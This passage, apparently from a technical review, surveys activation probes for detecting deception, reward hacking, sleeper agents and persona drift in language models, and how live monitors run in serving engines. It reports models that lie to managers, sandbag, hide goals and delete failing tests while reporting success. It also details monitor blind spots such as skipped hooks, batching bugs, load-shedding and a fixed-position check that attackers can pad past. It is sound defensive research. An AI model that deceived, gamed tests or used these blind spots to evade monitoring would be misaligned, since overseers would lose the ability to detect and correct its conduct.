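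### Errors, reflexes and roles

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Many false statements don't qualify, because the model may be wrong or may have learned a reflex in training. If developers fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner will conclude. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

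It is often hard to tell whether a model's misleading output is a reflex or a strategy. In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. These summaries got past the monitor, but the model may have written them out of habit, without planning to deceive, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag them.

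Researchers often try to get models to lie by putting them in a story, but a model that treats the prompt as fiction may only be playing a part, with no deceptive intent for a probe to detect. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

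A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour.

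Genuine cases of deception are scarce. In the most sophisticated examples that Smith and colleagues know of, the model always wrote out its deceptive reasoning. Such cases are easy to label, but a detector trained and tested only on them might miss deception that the model doesn't write out.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research trained their probes on pairs of prompts, one telling Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. They then tested the probes on cases where the model deceived without being directly told to. In one test, the model acts as a trading bot, trades on a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. Another test covers sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

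The probe's AUROC was 0.964 on role-play answers, and its reported recall was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (2026) replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After correction, recall fell to 73.2%, which means the probe would miss about a quarter of the deceptive answers.

Smith and colleagues question whether the trading test measures deception, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot named Alpha. The model may be deceiving its manager, or it may be playing a dishonest bot for a user who knows the scene is invented.

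A probe trained on instructed lies may also learn something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested this with examples in which truth conflicts with three other properties: how likely the text is, what the model's assigned persona believes, and whether the answer obeys the instruction. The table shows how well two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by AUROC.

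| Probe's training examples | Model's own answers | Truth conflicts with likelihood | Truth conflicts with persona's belief | Truth conflicts with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.862 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |

An AUROC of 0.170 means the probe usually ranked the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. That would happen if it mostly tracked obedience, since the obedient answers in this test are false. The test is somewhat unfair to a deception probe, though, because a user who asks for a false answer and gets one has not been deceived, so a perfect deception detector should not flag it.

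A probe may classify examples by the instruction in the prompt rather than by whether the model is being deceptive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 and found an AUROC above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers. This is suspiciously early for a judgement about honesty, and the paper suggests the probes may have been detecting the system prompt. It therefore excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. That may not remove the problem, because later layers can still carry information about the prompt.

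### Sleeper agents

An earlier test used neither stories nor instructions to lie. Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) reported that simple linear probes could detect them. This was early evidence that a probe could detect misbehaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

The weakness is that the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. A model trained to change its behaviour when it sees one phrase may do so through a single internal switch, and a switch that affects everything the model does next would be unusually easy to detect. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model deceives strategically or carries out a conditioned reflex. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such switch, so the result is weak evidence of how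 well probes would detect its deception.

### Different kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on many kinds of lie, which vary in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. *Did you lie?* reports that linear probes and an older method based on unrelated follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

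*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using four datasets from Liars' Bench. The table shows results for a logistic regression probe that read activations two thirds of the way up the model and raised an alarm at an estimated probability of 50%. For comparison, the last column shows results for a probe trained and tested on separate halves of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question.

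| Lie | AUROC | Recall | AUROC when trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions with dangerous uses | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

In the third row, the probe flagged 76% of the lies, but its AUROC of 0.31 suggests that it flagged an even larger share of the truthful answers.

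In the last row, the probe ranked lies as more honest than truths almost 90% of the time, possibly because the lies resemble polite refusals while the truthful answers admit to dangerous knowledge. A probe that partly tracked dangerous content would rank the lies as more honest. The last column shows that the activations contain something that separates lies from truths in each dataset, but it could be a quirk of that dataset.

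One response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could raise it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because they matched the probes after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and build probes for those.

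Deception may also be spread over many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes stopped working. They found 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. The models may represent deception in many ways at once, or the deceptive and honest texts may have differed in dozens of minor respects, each enough for a probe to tell them apart.

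### Training on knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by detecting knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. This leaves out deception through true but misleading statements. They still have to establish what the model believes, and they accept three kinds of evidence: the conversation contains the truth, for example in a tool's output; the model gives the true answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

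Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Most of the labels depend on the conversation itself, so they work for any competent model. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no. An honest answer followed by "No" counts as a falsehood, and so does a lie followed by "Yes", so the probe can't rely on the topic or on whether the first answer was a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they used another language model's labels as the reference. Only 5.5% of the conversations include written reasoning, and nearly all are artificial.

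To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and use the probe to score the activations for both possible replies. If the probe gives "No" a 0.9 probability of being false and "Yes" 0.2, the difference of 0.7 suggests that the agent did something it wasn't asked to do. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic. This method takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the extra question at every step.

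They tested the method on agents given a legitimate main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was much larger at a strict threshold. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, their most sensitive probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3, a large open model, did by reading the text.

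The comparison favours the probes because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning or system prompt. A monitor with access to the reasoning might do much better. The strongest commercial models also did badly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The false positive rate is per step, so if errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of honest 50-step runs. On BashArena, where runs are long, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false positives, which is harder when nobody knows what the agent might do.

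### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a monitor reading only the text could not detect. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal, such as making up citations on AI safety questions, and to deny having it. The text is not enough to identify the lie because the same denial is true when it comes from a version without that goal.

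On five of the eight models, the probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. Seven of the models came from *Did you lie?*, which had found probes ineffective on them, so the larger and more varied training set may have helped. But a much simpler method did about as well. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

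One of the models had a hidden goal that depended on the customer. When enterprise customers asked about hardware, it steered them towards a fictional cloud provider, but with free users it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. When a free user asked the same question, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, an audit that questions the model under the wrong persona could miss the goal even with a good probe.

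They give a similar explanation for their worst result, an AUROC of 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports the idea that the model didn't otherwise represent the goal. The explanation is plausible, but each use of it needs separate evidence like this. Otherwise, a developer could excuse any missed lie by claiming that the model believed what it said.

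### Reward hacking

Goodfire looked for reward hacking by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks and found it in 50–96% of attempts. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory when the instructions say to solve the problem, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is an evaluation. A model can recognise an evaluation and still solve the task honestly. The reported rates, and the measured accuracy of any probe, depend heavily on what the labeller counts as reward hacking.

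If half of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate gives 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are real. However, when cheating is this frequent or more so, it can be hard to find enough honest attempts to test the monitor's threshold. At a cheating rate of 96%, only 40 attempts are honest, which is far too few to check a false positive rate of 1%.

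Goodfire computed its direction as a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly to find out what it represented. One text describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test instead of in ordinary use. Another describes an image-conversion system that was caught hiding information in its output for later use. Neither text resembles the coding examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something general, such as gaming a measure or avoiding detection.

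These two texts don't establish the claim in Goodfire's title that models "know" they are reward hacking. Both describe cheating by something else, and the model was only reading them. The direction might also be active when a prompt warns an agent not to cheat, or when the agent considers a shortcut and rejects it, so these cases would be useful hard negatives. To show that the model knows what it is doing, researchers would need to compare cheating and honest attempts with the same visible content, or show that the signal disappears when the same shortcut is allowed.

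Goodfire, whose product area this is, also reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. The most convincing check would use labels that depend on neither the reasoning nor the probe, such as the record in Fel and colleagues' puzzles of whether the agent opened a forbidden file.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a separate monitor for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and does not test Goodfire's probes. Its classifier learns to tell a model trained entirely on examples of reward hacking from one trained on ordinary instructions. This makes labelling easy, but the classifier could learn traces of the training that are present even when the model answers honestly. In the test models, hacking examples made up between 5% and 90% of the training data. A score that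 rises with this share would therefore be weaker evidence that the monitor detects reward hacking than a score that is higher on the individual answers where the model cheated.

### Persona vectors

A model can also change character without telling a particular lie or cheating on a particular task. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to measure such changes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method can find the direction for a trait from a plain-language description.

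Suppose the trait is flattery. A language model turns a description of it into pairs of opposite instructions, one to flatter and one to be candid, and writes questions where the difference would show. The monitored model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge discards answers that don't follow their instructions. The developer averages the activations over the words of each remaining answer. The persona vector v is the difference between the mean activations for the flattering and candid answers.

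To predict the trait before the model answers, the monitor projects the activation at the last token of the prompt onto v. That activation helps determine the first word of the reply, so a high projection can warn of a flattering answer. But if half of the test prompts contain an instruction to flatter, the monitor may only be detecting that instruction. Predicting which of many ordinary prompts will lead to flattery is a harder and more useful test.

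The same vector, v, can show whether fine-tuning has changed the model's character. The developer runs the same neutral questions through the model before and after training and projects the change in the average activation onto v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and the average moves from (1, 2) to (4, 3), the change is (3, 1) and its projection is (3×3 + 4×1)/5 = 2.6. The developer can then compare 2.6 with the shift along v after harmless training. Fine-tuning can also rotate directions, as in Tsatsos's models, so it makes sense to recompute the vector on the new model and check that it agrees with the original.

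### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors require a developer to choose the traits in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far a model had moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant, whatever traits it had taken on. They asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers for each character. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations for each character. The axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for all the characters it fully played.

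This axis was close to the main direction along which the characters differed. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component of the character averages was more than 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Roles such as consultant and evaluator were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The average projection stayed in the normal range during coding and writing help, but fell far below it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, without any jailbreak attempt. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Because the position depends mostly on what the user has just said, a monitor should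 score every turn.

To test whether the projection predicts harm, they had the model play a role in one turn and then asked a harmful question in the next. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

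An alarm based on this axis would therefore flag many harmless conversations, including requested fiction and ordinary talk about feelings. It is more useful as a sign of higher risk that tells a second detector where to look. Lu and colleagues also used it to correct the model directly, with the formula

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a lower limit on the projection. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to raise a projection of 3 to 5, and it leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

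### Predicting unsafe answers from reasoning steps

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This gives a monitor more to examine, but the reasoning can be misleading. A model may write that a request is illegal and that it should refuse, and then answer anyway. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a model's activations predict its final answer better than its written reasoning does.

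Researchers gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each sentence of reasoning, they recorded the last token's final-layer activation, cut the reasoning off there, and had the model answer. An automatic judge labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. They then reduced the activations to 50 principal components and trained a logistic regression probe.

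The table compares the probe with the best text monitor on requests from the StrongReject benchmark. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold, and PR-AUC summarises them over all thresholds. Both range from 0 to 100. The text monitors include GPT-4.1-nano, which has no PR-AUC, and several trained classifiers.

| Model | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text monitor, PR-AUC |
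|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the highest F1 on every model, but a text classifier has a higher PR-AUC on both R1 models. Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict better than text. The results support this well for two of the s1.1 models but much less clearly for the R1 models. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students, who found the long reasoning tiring to read, but on only 60 examples.

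These scores don't measure how many unsafe answers the probe would detect, because Chan and colleagues treated safe answers, the rarer outcome in most of their data, as the class to detect. The models are also unusual because developers had trained them further on mathematics and science without repeating the safety training. The study covers only refusal of harmful requests.

The probe could often predict the outcome early. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 at the end. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) helps explain why F1 was already that high before reasoning. Its probes could barely predict refusals over most of the prompt, but their accuracy rose sharply near the prompt's end, before the visible reasoning began. Letting the models reason changed the outcome for at most 30% of prompts. So in many cases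 the probe is probably detecting a decision that the model has already largely made.

### A represented concept is not an intention

A probe can detect deception without reading the activations of the model that deceived. *AgentDecept* (2026) passed recorded runs of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe to score GLM's activations. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.979 on runs in which Gemini had falsified something. It detected 56.8% of these runs at a false positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. Since GLM was not itself deceiving anyone, the probe was detecting how GLM represented Gemini's conduct.

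When a model monitors its own conversations, a probe may also correctly detect the concept of deception while the model is behaving honestly. For example, a model has to represent deception to summarise a fraud trial or translate a con artist's letter. A probe meant to monitor conduct needs many such texts among its hard negatives.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with identical denials comes closer to measuring intent, because the words are the same and any difference in score must come from what training has put into the model. But it measures belief at most, since a model might deny its hidden goal either to mislead the user or because training rewarded that sentence.

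To get evidence that a model is deceiving on purpose, researchers have to change the situation and see how its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all the tests passed. Researchers could run it again with a note saying that the user saw the deletion. If the agent then admits the deletion, but still hides it from users who didn't see it, its report depends on what the user knows, which makes a simple reflex a less likely explanation. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind and expect agents to be better subjects than chatbots because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

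A model may also have no single direction for intent. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program doesn't need to represent that tactic, because it can find each attack through a separate search for good moves. A language model's deception might likewise have no common internal cause.

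A direction that reliably detects deception may not be part of what produces it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that how well a direction detects deception can differ from how well it controls it. Zou and colleagues' experiments showed a similar difference for the pleasantness directions.

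## Running the monitor while the model is generating

A live monitor works inside the serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. The monitor's arithmetic is simple, but the engine's speed optimisations can give it the wrong activations, or none, without an error message.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,200 tokens. The engine processes it in one pass or a few large chunks, and the hook receives one activation per token from the chosen layer. The monitor scores these activations in order. If the running score crosses the threshold, the system can refuse before the user sees any output.

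The engine then generates the answer one token per step. At each step the hook receives one activation, which belongs to the latest token and helps the model choose the next one. A token's activation therefore arrives one step after the model chose that token, so scoring the last token of an answer takes an extra step.

This code does the job for a single request, in the style of PyTorch, the library that most open models use:

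```
v = v / v.norm()                         # direction, scaled to length 1
score, alarm = 0.0, False                # reset for every request
def hook(layer, inputs, output):
    global score, alarm
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    for x in h[0].float():               # one activation per new token
        z = (x - mean) @ v               # centred projection
        score = a * z + (1 - a) * score  # moving average
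        if score > threshold: alarm = True
model.model.layers[14].register_forward_hook(hook)
```

The direction `v` and the average activation `mean` come from the training data, and `a` is the weight of the newest token. The fifth line handles models that return the activations inside a tuple. The hook returns nothing, so it doesn't change the model's output. The program that generates the tokens checks `alarm` after each step and decides what to do.

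### Keeping users apart

The code above assumes one user. A busy engine processes many requests together, and Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated prompts into one long list. When a request finishes, a new one can take its place in the batch. The monitor therefore has to store each running score under the request's identifier, not its position in the batch, and start a new score for each request.

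Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, attached scores to batch positions and removed the reset, leaving the probes and thresholds unchanged. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and the system released 878 answers to HarmBench prompts that the correct version had refused. An offline test of the probe would not reveal this bug, because it appears only when requests share a batch.

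### Reading the wrong numbers

A hook in the wrong place can go unnoticed because it still returns a vector of the right length. If the direction came from the raw residual stream but the hook reads the activation after a normalisation layer, the scores are often too small to ever trigger an alert. In vLLM, a layer in many models returns its latest update and the running total as two separate vectors, so a hook that reads only the first misses everything that earlier layers contributed.

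Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one. In the code above, `layers[14]` is the fifteenth layer, since Python counts from zero. vLLM's extraction feature numbers activations by how many layers the model has completed, so it numbers the output of `layers[14]` as 15. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so scores from the wrong layer can look plausible even though recall is lower.

vLLM's documentation page *Hidden State Extraction* notes that the engine saves the last layer's output before the final normalisation. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library often used to train probes, typically returns that output after normalisation.

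If the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, differs between the monitor's training and its use, the model receives different tokens. For example, the serving system might add a default system prompt that the training examples lacked. Such a mismatch usually shifts all scores together, and it harms detection most when the direction is read at a formatting token. Comparing the token IDs in training and in use will show the difference even when the visible text is the same.

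Reduced precision matters most for very large entries. Near 2,500, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16, so rounding can change an entry by up to 8. If the direction has a value of 0.1 in that coordinate, an error of 8 changes the projection by 0.8. Converting to 32 bits, as the code does, avoids further rounding in the dot product but can't undo rounding that happened earlier in the model.

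Even a correct monitor may give different answers for the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice, their probes' decisions differed for 0.8–6.3% of the pairs, because a request's activations depend slightly on which other requests are in the same batch. These small differences can also change the generated text. Every pair matched in a slower mode that removes the effect of batching.

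A large model may run across several devices, each doing part of the calculation. A hook can then collect fragments of a vector or duplicate copies of it. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model spread over eight GPUs, Goodfire read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, when each one held the complete vector.

Developers can catch most of these mistakes by running a few dozen texts through both the training code and the serving engine, then comparing the token numbers, activations and final scores. The activations should agree up to rounding. Even a cosine similarity of 0.97 could well mean that the hook is on the wrong layer.

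### When the hook doesn't run

Inference engines save time by recording a sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it at every step without running the Python code around it. An ordinary hook is Python code, so it may run only while the engine makes the recording. The score then stops updating and the monitor raises no alarms, just as it would if the traffic were harmless.

Turning the recordings off fixes this but slows generation considerably. With a Python hook, Zhang and colleagues' engine kept only 35–49% of its normal throughput (the tokens it produces per second across all users). *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports slowdowns of 34–60% with ordinary PyTorch hooks at seven points in every layer.

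A better solution is to make the copying step part of the recording. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that does this by default and runs ordinary hooks only when the recordings are turned off. Zhang and colleagues also store the current step number with each activation. If the number is out of date, the copy has failed, and the system refuses the request.

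This check makes failures of the monitor visible, but it also means that they interrupt the service. Under heavy load, Yu and colleagues' system can instead stop observing some requests so that the model doesn't slow down. That is sensible for research, but in a safety monitor it would leave some users unmonitored at busy times, and an attacker could try to cause this by sending a lot of traffic.

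The monitor also misses tokens when the engine reuses results from an earlier prompt. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. The engine saves its intermediate results for that text and skips the computation next time, so those tokens produce no new activations. The sign of this is that a prompt's score changes when the user sends it again.

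Caching doesn't affect a monitor that uses only the last token of the prompt, because vLLM always computes that token. A monitor that keeps a running score can save the score alongside the cached text and continue from there, since the score at any token depends only on the text up to that point. The operator has to discard the saved scores whenever the probe changes. The engine can also cache the activations themselves, though this takes far more memory. vLLM's extraction feature works this way, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*.

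Speculative decoding, another common optimisation, can produce activations for text that never appears in the output. A small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, so a hook on the main model also records activations for the rejected tokens. The monitor has to remove their effect from the running score. Zhang and colleagues' system avoids this problem because it does not start when speculative decoding is on.

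### What the monitor costs

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each entry of the activation. A probe that reads every layer therefore needs about

2 × layers × width

operations per token, where the width is the number of entries. A separate classifier that reads the text needs about two operations per parameter for each token.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations, compared with 8 billion for a classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter version. They assumed 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but the released 27B model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which raises the probe's total to about 667,000. The classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many operations, so the correction doesn't affect their argument. A probe on a single layer of the 27B model needs about 11,000 operations.

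The 27B model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so even the all-layer probe adds about 0.001% to the arithmetic. Measured slowdowns are much larger because most of the added time goes to copying data and coordinating the GPU with the rest of the machine. When the work stayed on the GPU, Zhang and colleagues' monitors reduced throughput by at most 3.6%. The reduction was smaller on larger models, at 0.6–1.4% for those with 8 to 32 billion parameters, because the monitor's work stays nearly constant as the model grows.

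The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives similar figures for a probe on Ling-3.0-flash. The probe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%. Scoring the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by 0.9–2.3%.

A more elaborate monitor can add much more delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports a delay of about 2.3 milliseconds per generated token on Qwen3-8B, which would add about 1.2 seconds to a 500-token answer.

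What each monitor has to store affects throughput more than the number of monitors does. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 monitors at once on Gemma-2-9B, reading every token at all 42 layers. Linear probes that updated their scores as each layer ran kept 95–96% of normal throughput. Small neural networks and sparse autoencoder probes, which stored several hundred kilobytes of combined activations per request, kept only 66–81%. Many of these probes had random weights, so the experiment measured only computational overhead, not detection accuracy.

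A separate classifier also requires loading a second model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), the serving model with a probe used 6.5–7.0 GB of memory, while adding a separate guard model raised the total to 8.0–22.8 GB. Zhang and colleagues found that filtering finished answers with Llama Guard 3 added 9.6% to the running time, compared with 3.7% for their probes.

### Block, pause, escalate or log

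The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a few more tokens could do and how often the alarm is wrong.

| Response | When it acts | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Before the answer starts, or partway through | The user loses a legitimate answer |
| Pause | Before an agent's next action | The task waits for a decision |
| Escalate | While a stronger check runs | Extra computation, and a delay if the text waits |
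| Log | At any time, even after the answer | Reviewers' time |

Blocking at the end of the prompt is the simplest option, because there is no answer to withdraw, but it can't catch harm that becomes clear only in the answer. A service that streams its answers, showing each token as the model produces it, can stop an answer partway but can't take back what the user has already read. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the whole answer until it is finished, but this makes users wait.

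A short buffer is a reasonable compromise. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score +6, the threshold is 2, and the moving average gives the newest token a weight of 0.1. The average crosses the threshold at the seventh harmful token, so if the service always holds back the latest seven tokens, the user sees none of the harmful passage. At 50 tokens per second, this delays the output by 0.14 seconds. Real scores rise less cleanly, so a real buffer would need to be longer.

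A single later check can work better than checking after every token. Zhang and colleagues compared the two using Qwen3-4B, with the single check at the 64th token of the answer. The single check cut the share of HarmBench prompts that produced a harmful answer from 39.4% to 3.3%, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. With a check after every token, the harmful share was 5.5% and refusals of safe prompts reached 5.2%. Half of the alarms from checking every token came within the first 14 tokens, when there was little evidence to go on.

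But the single check doesn't cover anything after the 64th token, so an attacker who knew about it could ask for a harmless paragraph first. Some answers also end before the check, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to release them unchecked.

Pausing suits agents better than chats because an agent that is about to delete files or send money can usually wait a minute, and the action may be impossible to undo. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a probe reads the last token of the prompt before the agent acts and estimates the chance that the next action will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

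With escalation, the operator has to choose whether to pause streaming during the second check. If streaming continues, a two-second check lets through another 100 tokens at the speed assumed above.

Logging doesn't interrupt users, so it is sensible for a new monitor while the operator measures its false alarms on real traffic. It doesn't stop unwanted behaviour in the current conversation, but it can reveal a pattern across many conversations from one account. vLLM's extraction feature is suitable only for logging, because the engine returns the location of the saved activations with the finished output.

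### What stored activations reveal

Stored activations can reveal a user's text. The first token's activation depends only on that token, so someone with the model's weights could try every token in the vocabulary until one produced the same activation. They could then keep that token and find the second the same way, and so on through the conversation. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an 8,000-token conversation would take at most 1.2 billion trials, each one token long. That much computing is feasible for a small model, so operators should protect stored activations as carefully as the text.

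The files that vLLM saves contain the token IDs next to the activations, so nobody would need to go to this trouble with them. By default, the files go into the server's temporary folder. The documentation warns against letting untrusted users choose where to save them, because those users could then write files anywhere on the server.

There is usually little reason to store activations. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of activations for 8,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB. The token IDs for the same text take up about 32 kB, and anyone with the model can recompute the activations from them. A monitor can therefore score each activation on the GPU and discard it immediately. The operator still needs to keep some text for setting thresholds and testing new model versions, but a limited sample is enough.

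Scores reveal much less than activations, but they can still be sensitive. A high score for self-harm or extremism is a guess about a person that may be wrong, and per-token scores also show where in the conversation the subject came up. For each refusal, Zhang and colleagues record the rule that fired, the score, the threshold, the token position and the monitor version, which is enough to investigate a complaint or find a faulty rule. For conversations without an alarm, daily counts and a small random sample, deleted on a fixed date, would usually be enough.

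## Passing alarms to a stronger check: what deployed systems report

An operator can tolerate many more false alarms from a probe if each alarm only triggers a closer check. Engineers call this a cascade. A detector that needs little compute screens every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one, usually a language model that reads the text, checks the few that look suspicious. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described cascades that begin with activation probes, but they have published very different amounts of evidence.

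### Two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds on the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the score is τ₁ or lower, the exchange passes.
- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the system flags the exchange immediately.
- If the score lies between the two, a language model decides.

Suppose τ₁ is 0 and τ₂ is 6. A request for help patching a mail server scores −1.4 and passes. A request for a program that breaks into the server scores 3.1, so the language model reads it. A request that scores 7 sets off the alarm straight away.

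The lower threshold largely determines how much computation the system uses. It also limits the whole system's recall, because harmful exchanges that score below it never reach the language model. The upper threshold saves little computation when harm is rare, since few exchanges score that high. It is more useful for avoiding the language model's mistakes on exchanges where the probe is almost certainly right. Anthropic and OpenAI describe cascades without an upper threshold, in which every alarm from the probe goes to the next stage.

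If the system sends a share q of exchanges to the language model, the average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + q·c₂

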